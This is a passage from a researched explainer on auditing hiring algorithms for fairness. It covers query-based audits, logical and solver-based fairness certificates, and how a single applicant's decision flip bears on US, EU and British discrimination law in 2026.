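| Adult, equal opportunity | 0.075 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

The closer the difference is to the tolerance, the harder it is to reach a verdict. Using the network's raw output instead of its yes-or-no decisions reduced the average number of queries for demographic parity on ACS from 2,349 to 708. It didn't help with equal opportunity, where the raw-output audit was mostly inconclusive on both data sets. Raw-output audits also test differences in average output, which are not the same as differences in acceptance rates.

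For comparison, the researchers ran audits that used the whole query budget, and these were nearly always right. But for equal opportunity on Adult, the audits sampled all 3,362 people used to define the right answer, so their results could not be wrong.

If the process didn't stop early, this auditor would reach no verdict after checking all 200 of the invented employer's applicants. The final logarithm is about 2.4, just below the 2.77 needed to find a violation. The observed difference of 0.20 is four times the tolerance, but 200 people are too few to reach that threshold. By contrast, two people can be enough to prove individual unfairness, though even a large random sample can't rule it out.

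An owner can also change the model after the audit. An earlier approach required the model's predictions for the people in the audit to stay the same, which effectively prevented almost any change. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) instead assume that the owner tells the auditor which models it might switch to. In weak auditing, the auditor looks for one of these models that has the same parity difference as the current one, while in strong auditing, the auditor looks for every such model. They prove that both are possible for any finite set of models, but not for every set of unlimited complexity.

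Although this protects a group measure, the employer could still switch to a rule that has the same parity difference but fails all 80 people who used to pass. An auditor who had checked individual decisions would therefore have to start again after every update.

### Proving bias from the reasons for a decision

A search that finds no unfair decisions doesn't prove that a classifier is fair. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) shows how to use logic to determine whether a classifier with yes-or-no features is fair.

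A sufficient reason for a decision is a minimal set of the person's characteristics that guarantees the decision, whatever their other characteristics are. Minimal means that removing any characteristic from the set would break the guarantee. A decision is biased if changing only the person's protected characteristics could change it. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains at least one protected characteristic.

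If at least one reason for a decision contains no protected feature, the person's unprotected features guarantee the decision, so changing the protected ones can't affect it. If every reason contains a protected feature, the unprotected features aren't enough to guarantee the decision, so some change to the protected ones must reverse it.

Their example is a college that admits applicants with good grades who also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected features. The table gives the reasons for the decision on each of the five applicants they discuss.

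| Applicant | Passed exam | Male | Rich hometown | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | no | yes | yes | admitted | good grades and male; good grades and rich hometown | yes |
| Scott | no | yes | no | admitted | good grades and male | yes |
| Heather | no | no | yes | admitted | good grades and rich hometown | yes |
| Nancy | no | no | no | rejected | failed exam, not male and no rich hometown | yes |
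| Lisa | yes | no | yes | admitted | good grades and exam; good grades and rich hometown | no |

All five have good grades. Changing one feature at a time also misses a combined effect in Bob's case. He loses his place only when both his sex and his hometown change, which gives him the same record as Nancy. A decision can be biased even if the reasons for it don't all include the same protected features.

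Lisa's admission is unbiased, because good grades and the exam would be enough for anyone. But one of her sufficient reasons includes her hometown, which proves that the classifier is biased. Since that reason is minimal, good grades alone don't guarantee admission. There must therefore be someone with good grades whom the college rejects but would admit if they came from a different hometown. Nancy is such a person, and Heather has the same record except for a rich hometown. An auditor can therefore prove that a classifier is biased by examining an unbiased decision.

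The same reasoning works for the invented employer if the features it uses have a limited number of values. We again assume that test results run from 0 to 10 and experience from 0 to 20 years, and we treat the gap as protected.

- Dana's rejection has one sufficient reason, which contains all three of her features. Without any one of them, another applicant could pass. The reason includes the gap, so the decision is biased.
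- Erin's rejection has one sufficient reason, her 5 years of experience. Even with a perfect test result and no gap she would score only 55, so the decision is unbiased.
- An applicant with 13 years of experience, a test result of 5 and no gap passes with 80 points. One sufficient reason is the experience and the test result, so the decision is unbiased. Another is the experience and the absence of a gap, which proves that the classifier is biased.

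Both records in the pair behind the last proof have 13 years of experience and a test result of 0. The one without a gap scores 65 and passes, but the one with a gap scores 57. Like a search, the logic gives every possible record equal weight, even if no applicant ever has that record. If only the group label counts as protected, the logic proves that the employer's classifier is unbiased, because no reason ever contains the label.

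Many classifiers that use numbers internally can also be turned into logical formulas. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2021) lists Bayesian networks, random forests and some neural networks, provided their features are discrete. A decision can have an enormous number of sufficient reasons, but Darwiche and Hirth's algorithm summarizes them all in one circuit. It runs in time proportional to the size of the classifier's own circuit, so the main obstacle is producing a classifier circuit of manageable size.

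### Certificates from solvers

Researchers often use optimization software to certify a neural network, which means proving a limit on how unfair it can be. Akash and colleagues give their solver two copies of the network, with inputs that must be identical except for the protected features. The solver searches for the inputs that make the two outputs differ most. If it proves that the largest possible difference is at most 0.05, the network is individually fair for all inputs at that tolerance. If not, the solver can produce a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by more than 0.05.

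HyFair's developers compared it with an earlier tool, Fairify, on 20 neural networks of 10 to 318 neurons. HyFair found more discriminatory records in 17 of them. On one network trained on the Adult dataset, HyFair took half a second on average to find the first discriminatory record, while Fairify took 82 seconds.

HyFair certified two of the networks as fair, but Fairify reported discriminatory records in both, averaging 0.6 per run for one and 8.4 for the other. A certificate and a counterexample can't both be valid for the same property. The tools may have checked slightly different properties, since a score that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the decision but stays within a tolerance of 0.05. One of the tools may also have made an error. An auditor who relies on a certificate should at least run the network on any reported counterexample, which takes a fraction of a second.

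### Local, global and distributional guarantees

A guarantee for the whole input space also has to cover people who don't exist. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) gave the example of a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan. Earlier methods that covered such cases were limited to networks with a few dozen hidden neurons, and training a fair network with only 32 took up to 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors.

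They distinguish three guarantees:

- A local guarantee covers one person. It limits how much the output can change for anyone within a distance δ of that person.
- A global guarantee applies the same limit around every possible record.
- A distributional guarantee limits the average change across a population, and across all other populations that differ from it by no more than a chosen amount, γ.

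Calculating the exact local limit is slow, so Wicker and colleagues replace it with a slightly larger one that is easy to find. They draw a box around all the records within distance δ and pass the box's lower and upper bounds through the network, layer by layer. This gives a lowest and a highest possible output and takes about as long as two ordinary predictions.

In the gradual version of the employer's rule, suppose the metric ignores gaps and adds up the differences in experience and test results, and δ is 0.5. The box around Dana runs from 7.5 to 8.5 on both features and includes people with and without a gap. Scores in the box range from 52 to 68, so the chance of passing ranges from 0.30 to 0.70. The certificate guarantees that nobody similar to Dana has a chance more than 0.40 away from hers. This is correct but looser than it could be, since the true maximum is 0.26. The difference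 arises because the corners of the box contain people who are further than 0.5 from Dana.

Wicker and colleagues used this method to train a network with 4,096 hidden neurons in under an hour on a laptop. They also tried several ways of training networks with two layers of 256 neurons on US census data. The table shows the results for predicting income, with sex as the protected attribute. Each limit is the largest average change in the output that the method could not rule out.

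| Training method | Accuracy | Average local limit | Distributional limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex removed from the inputs | 82.0% | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.895 | 0.995 |
| Penalty on the local limit | 77.1% | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Penalty on an estimate of the distributional violation | 76.3% | 0.035 | 0.095 |
| Penalty on the distributional limit itself | 72.5% | 0.002 | 0.042 |

The output runs from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 means that the method could prove nothing, not that the network is unfair. Certification methods often give such results for networks that were not trained for certification, and the limits get looser as networks get larger. SenSR, which passed the statistical test on Adult, gets almost no guarantee here.

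The strongest guarantee reduced accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, and it limits only the average change in output. With 1,000 people and a limit of 0.042, the output could in theory change from one extreme to the other for as many as 42 people, as long as it didn't change at all for anyone else. Someone like Dana should therefore ask for a local certificate for her own record.

The researchers also tested whether their choice of γ was realistic by training networks on data from California and checking them on other US states, setting γ from the measured differences between the states' populations. The certified limits held, and for networks trained with the new penalties, the limits were fairly close to the worst unfairness observed. The researchers acknowledge that even their largest networks are smaller than many in commercial use.

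### Newer certificates

FairProof issues a certificate for each decision. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a review of cryptographic certificates for models, each client receives the model's output and a proven bound on individual fairness at their own record. Cryptography keeps the model secret. A company can't improve the result by supplying flattering test data, because the certificate concerns a real client. But FairProof produces certificates only once the model is in use, so it gives a regulator no assurance before then.

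*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) tries to provide that assurance through training. It starts with a network that is provably fair across all possible inputs, then trains it in a way meant to keep it fair. Fairify confirmed that the starting networks were fair for every data set in the study, but it did not check the trained networks. Their guarantee depends on the training method, and the paper supports it with empirical tests. In the same tests, about 97% of the cases met the individual fairness condition after ordinary training on census data, but only about 26% did on law school data.

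All these proofs take the similarity metric as given. The invented employer can get a perfect global certificate if the metric ignores only the group label, but not if it also ignores gaps. An employer that publishes a certificate should therefore also publish the metric, including which features count as differences between applicants.

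## Using individual findings under discrimination law

If Dana complains, the value of her decision flip depends on which law she uses. The table assumes that that law protects group B.

| Claim | What Dana must show first | What her flip adds |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | The employer rejected her because of her group | Very little, since changing the group label leaves her at 56 points |
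| Disparate impact (US) | A particular practice disproportionately harms her group | The practice cost her a pass |
| Screening out a disabled person (US) | A selection criterion screens out someone with a disability | Most of what she needs, if a disability caused her gap |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | A neutral criterion would put her group at a particular disadvantage | An example of how the criterion works |
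| Indirect discrimination (Great Britain) | The same, and that it disadvantages her personally | The personal part |

In every row except the first, the employer can still win by justifying the criterion.

Disparate treatment law comes closest to the logic of rescoring. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described the test for causation as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. But that test changes the protected attribute, and Dana's flip came from changing the gap, so she would also need evidence of the employer's motive.

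### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, requires the claimant to identify a particular practice that causes the disparity. The claimant may treat a whole selection process as one practice only if its elements can't be separated for analysis. Anyone with the invented employer's scoring rule can separate them, so Dana would probably have to show the effect of the gap deduction itself.

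The deduction applies to 60 members of B and 20 of A, a difference too large to put down to chance. But it changes the result for only eight people in B and three in A. If those 11 were drawn at random from all 200 applicants, at least eight would come from B about 11% of the time. So even when it is certain that the deduction made Dana fail, whether it makes more people fail in B than in A is still open to dispute. Records from earlier hiring rounds might settle that question. An auditor should report both how many people the deduction applies to and how many results it changes, because each side will prefer a different count.

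**Justification.** The employer must then show that the deduction is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The best evidence would be that people with gaps do worse work than others with the same experience and test result. In the earlier split by gap status, only eight applicants with a gap passed, so the employer could have observed the work of at most eight from this round, too few to show much.

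The employer would face a much lower standard under the legal opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel issued in June 2026. Under that opinion, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and only those with no plausible connection to the job would be unlawful. The employer could argue that skills fade during a career break and would probably win without any data.

**A less discriminatory alternative.** If the employer justifies the deduction, Dana can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that works equally well and has less disparate impact. She could propose scoring everyone without the deduction and passing the best 80. An auditor can rescore the same applicants to measure the effect on each group, but needs job performance data to show that the new list is as good. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity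 Tests for Measuring Fairness* notes that very few claimants succeed at this step. It also cites research showing that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in their disparities, which should make alternatives easier to find when an algorithm makes the decisions.

A flip caused by a proxy establishes one causal link but does not settle the other legal questions. For example, if Dana were applying to fly passenger aircraft and had not flown for three years because of the gap, rescoring would produce the same flip, but the deduction would be easy to defend.

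The individual finding matters again if the claimants win. Title VII bars a court from ordering an employer to hire someone, or to pay lost wages, if the employer rejected that person for a reason other than discrimination. Dana's score of 64 without the deduction helps her. Erin's score of 46 would help the employer, even though she also lost 8 points to the same unlawful practice.

### Repairing the rule can create a new claim

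An employer that accepts Dana's finding must still avoid disparate treatment in its response. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. A lottery open only to B's rejected applicants would be an even clearer case of disparate treatment, because it uses the group label directly.

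Dropping the deduction for everyone is safer, but the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The employer would be in a stronger position if it dropped the deduction because gaps don't predict poor work, and recorded that reason before counting how many more members of B would pass.

### *Connecticut v. Teal* and the bottom line

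Connecticut required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written test. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), so the Black pass rate was 0.68 times the white pass rate. The state then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (14%).

Four Black employees who had failed the test, including Winnie Teal, sued. The state replied that the "bottom line" showed no discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1982 by five votes to four. Title VII forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities because of race, and the majority reasoned that an employer can't make up for discrimination against some employees by treating other members of their group well.

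The four dissenting justices objected that a disparate impact claim rests on results for a group, so the employer should be able to answer it with results for that group. The majority's position is easier to defend if we think of the disparity as a sum of injuries to individuals, as Zatz does.

Suppose the hypothetical employer held its lottery, reached a ratio of 1, and did not draw Dana. Under *Teal*, that ratio would not defeat her claim. She would still need group evidence, because the claimants in *Teal* had to show that the test itself had a disparate impact. The employer could also argue that *Teal* doesn't extend to one component of a score. Connecticut's test excluded anyone who failed it, however strong they were otherwise, whereas an applicant can offset the gap deduction with 1.6 more years of experience.

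### What is wrong with the four-fifths rule

Raghavan and Kim explain why it is a legal mistake to show a disparity, or rule one out, by comparing the ratio with 0.8. The 1978 guidelines included the figure to help agencies decide which employers to investigate, and expressly excluded its use in resolving individual complaints. The Supreme Court noted in 1988 that courts had treated it as no more than a rule of thumb. Judges have found disparate impact at ratios above 0.8 and rejected claims at ratios below it, especially with small samples.

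The four-fifths rule is also crude, because a ratio can hide the size of the difference. In Raghavan and Kim's example, an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the rule, while one that hires 90% and 73% passes. The usual remedy is a test of statistical significance, but with enough data it will detect differences too small to matter.

Further problems arise when developers use the rule as a target. A vendor chooses its own test data, so it can improve the ratio without changing the model. If the invented employer added 20 strong candidates from B to its test data, B's pass rate would rise from 30 in 100 to 50 in 120. The ratio would rise to 0.83, but Dana would still fail. An employer can also choose a cut-off at which the pass rates are close, even though its ranking still favours one group at later stages.

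In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), Watkins, McKenna and Chen blame computer scientists for turning one part of a legal procedure into a general definition of fairness and building it into popular software. They call this "epistemic trespassing". Raghavan and Kim are less dismissive of comparing acceptance rates. These comparisons don't use recorded outcomes, so they can reveal a disparity even if biased supervisors produced those outcomes. They are a reasonable place to start, provided nobody treats the result as conclusive.

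### Are algorithms easier to challenge than people?

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate impact law works well for algorithms, although many legal scholars think it works badly. They reason that an algorithm applies the same criteria to every applicant, which makes the statistics cleaner, and that investigators can run it again with altered inputs. It is also a single process, without a human manager's moods, habits and unspoken motives.

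These properties help plaintiffs show a common practice, a requirement that has defeated many claims. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, because thousands of managers had made the decisions in their own ways and there was no common practice to challenge. A hiring algorithm used on every applicant is a common practice. An expert can also test alternatives to it by removing a feature and measuring the result, which isn't possible with a manager's judgement.

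The argument works very well for the invented employer, whose rule anyone could check by hand, but it is weaker for language models. Kim and Eisler accept that the same input can give different outputs, but point out that patterns across a population remain stable. Those patterns are enough for group evidence but don't help a single applicant much, given that Ul Haq and colleagues found that rerunning unchanged CVs through one model removed 30% of the people who belonged on its shortlists.

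Kim and Eisler also think companies will struggle to justify models they can't explain. Whether they will depends on what counts as a justification. An employer could show that an unexplained score predicts job performance, and under the Office of Legal Counsel's standard it might have to show even less.

Kim and Eisler blame the shortage of successful cases on a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler would let testers with invented profiles sue, make employers report outcomes by group, and give regulators a right to see aggregate results. They model the employer reports on the EEO-1 form, on which large employers report the composition of their workforce. However, the EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose abolishing that form, according to Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein in *EEOC Proposes to Rescind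 All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*.

### US law in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law, but the law remains in place. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and tells agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, the EEOC then announced that from 30 September 2025 it would no longer investigate charges based solely on disparate impact.

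The Office of Legal Counsel gave a constitutional argument for this policy in its opinion of 9 June 2026. It argued that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" probable intentional discrimination, and would apply three limits together: a justification that is easy for employers to make, strict proof that the challenged practice caused the disparity, and proof of an equally effective alternative, taking cost into account.

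This reading would make Dana's case hard to prove, because if a learning algorithm set the weights, nobody may have had a motive for the gap deduction. Her best evidence of intent would be the employer's refusal to drop the deduction after learning that an equally good rule was available.

In a 1 July rebuttal, summarized in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), former EEOC leaders argue that since 1964, Title VII has prohibited practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the motive. They also argue that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that no other justice joined. Husch Blackwell advises employers that the opinion doesn't amend the statute or bind the courts. Applicants can still sue, but they will often have to do so without the agency's help.

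The federal government is withdrawing the 1978 guidelines in stages. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July. For private employers, Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Losing the four-fifths figure would have a limited effect on claimants because it was never the legal test, but employers would lose the standard federal instructions for validating employment tests.

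States are divided over disparate impact. On 17 September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states issued joint guidance that it remains valid and enforceable under state and federal law, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. Some states have written the doctrine into their statutes, and a few have also adopted the 1978 guidelines. By contrast, Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits systems built or used with intent to discriminate and states that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show that intent, according to the National Law Review. Dana's prospects may therefore depend on where she applied.

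### Employment gaps in *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading US case on hiring algorithms includes a complaint much like Dana's. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. About 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's tools, according to court filings reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

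The court has let the claims proceed in stages. In 2024 it accepted that a software vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In 2025 it allowed applicants over 40 to proceed together on the age claim, describing Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy". In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, and in July she refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal.

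Her ruling of 22 June 2026 is the most relevant to proxies. She declined to dismiss a claim that the software violates the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) by using indicators of disability, including gaps in employment history. The plaintiff, who has had asthma and cancer, had previously had this claim dismissed. HR Dive reports that the judge allowed it this time because the amended complaint connected the plaintiff's rejections to screening based on medical leave and on patterns of treatment and recovery. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

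The ADA is unusually well suited to individual findings because its ban on unjustified selection criteria covers those that screen out "an individual with a disability" as well as a class of people. If cancer treatment had caused Dana's employment gap, she might not need to show that 60 members of B have gaps and only 20 of A do. She would need evidence of why she stopped working, which rescoring can't provide, and the employer could still defend the deduction as job-related.

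### A ratio in New York, an explanation in Europe

New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The auditor reports disparate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, each relative to the category with the highest selection rate. The employer must publish the results and give candidates ten business days' notice before using the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the invented employer could publish its ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool. The required audit also leaves out age and disability, the subject of two of the main claims against Workday.

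Enforcement was weak for the first two years. Mills reports that state auditors called it "ineffective" in December 2025, and that the city began proactive investigations and issued its first real fines in 2026, with penalties of up to 1,500 dollars per violation per day.

European Union law gives Dana information about her own case instead. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used her data. It added that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result.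 For Dana, that would mean being told of a decision flip, that she would have passed without the gap.

The right covers only decisions without real human involvement, but it can still apply to an outside scoring company. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The same might be true of a vendor that scores job applicants.

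Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers hiring decisions even when a person had the final say. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, is therefore the firmer basis for a request about a decision made in 2026.

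An applicant in New York can learn that B passes at three-fifths of A's rate without finding out that the gap cost her a pass, while an applicant in the EU may find that out without seeing the two groups' pass rates. A US lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, could change this. The plaintiffs, who filed in January 2026, argue that a company that scores applicants is a consumer reporting agency. If they win, Mills expects applicants to gain rights to see and correct their profiles, whether or not the scores discriminate.

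### Indirect discrimination in the EU and Britain

The EU's nearest equivalent to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. A neutral criterion is unlawful if it would put people from a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. In the US, the Office of Legal Counsel reads "necessity" in business necessity as "helpful", which is a less strict word than "necessary".

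Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell examined how EU courts apply this test in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They found no fixed threshold for an unlawful disparity and no consistent statistic for measuring one. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a disadvantage is too large, often without numbers. Wachter and her colleagues call this approach contextual equality and conclude that no software can settle whether a system complies with it. They propose that companies supply conditional demographic disparity, the measure that Calegari later applied to school results, as standard evidence for judges to interpret.

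This flexibility means a finding like Dana's can be useful even without full statistics, because an example can help a court see how a criterion works against a group. The information may be hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn about the person who got the job, but that a national court could count an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one sign of discrimination.

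Britain's Equality Act 2010 explicitly requires that the criterion put the claimant at the same disadvantage as the group. *Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a civil service promotion test that ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody could explain why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain it, but that the employer could defeat an individual's claim by showing that something else had caused that person to fail, such as not turning up. Dana would therefore not need a causal model of why gaps are more common in B. Erin would have difficulty because she fails even without the deduction.

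Holli Sargeant and Måns Magnusson proposed a measure based on UK law in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024). They object that most fairness measures treat any difference in predictions as suspect, even though some differences may be accurate and lawful. Their alternative, conditional estimation parity, requires that among people with the same legitimate features, a model's estimates are no further from the true probabilities for one group than for the other.

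Suppose 70% of people with 8 years of experience and a test result of 8 would do the job well, with or without a gap. A model estimates 0.70 for those without a gap and 0.60 for those with one. If gaps are as common among these people as in their groups overall, the average error is −0.06 in B and −0.02 in A, so the model fails the criterion. But if only 60% of those with a gap would do well, every estimate is correct and the model satisfies the criterion, although B's average estimate is still lower than A's.

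This criterion fits the legal idea of justification better than demographic parity does, because it distinguishes an accurate penalty from an arbitrary one. It has two familiar weaknesses. First, nobody observes the true probabilities, least of all for applicants the employer rejected. Second, if the gap counts as a legitimate feature, the criterion compares only people with the same gap status, so the error is −0.10 in both groups and the criterion is met even if the penalty is baseless.

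### What to record about Dana

An auditor can't know which of these claims Dana will bring, or whether the employer will be the one relying on the audit. The record should therefore contain enough detail for either side to repeat the audit and dispute it.

| Entry | Dana's case | What the employer might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Application as the software received it | 8 years, test result 8, gap; date and source of each item | The data contained a mistake |
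| Rule in force that day | All weights, threshold of 60, software version | The auditor tested a later version |
| Change of group label | 56 points before and after | This shows that there was no disparate treatment |
| Removal of the gap | 56 points before, 64 after, nothing else changed | The altered record is unrealistic |
| Effect on the groups | Deduction applied to 60 in B and 20 in A; result changed for 8 and 3 | The numbers are too small |
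| Cause of the gap | Dana's account and any documents | The gap has nothing to do with a protected attribute |
| Relevance to the job | Performance of past hires with and without gaps | Gaps predict poor work |
| Alternative rule | Score without the deduction; date proposed and the employer's answer | It selects worse employees or costs more |

If the auditor also compared Dana with similar applicants, the record should give the metric, the number of neighbours and the date the auditor chose both. It should list every version of the test the auditor ran, including those that found nothing. For a language model, it should contain the full prompt and the result of every run. It should also state how the auditor determined which applicants belong to B, because a guess based on names is easier to challenge than an answer on a form.

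These records may be lost unless someone deliberately keeps them. The EEOC's July 2026 proposal would repeal the EEO-1 form and federal rules on preserving employment records. California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, but many states have no such rule. Dana's lawyer should ask the employer in writing, as early as possible, to preserve the scoring rule and the applicant data.

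Who commissions the audit can matter as much as its contents. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge in the Workday case refused to order the company to hand over its bias-testing data, because the company's lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it. If the invented employer's lawyers order the audit, Dana may never see the line that shows her passing with 64 points. If she hires her own expert, she can use the finding, but the expert will need a court order or the employer's consent to run the scoring rule.
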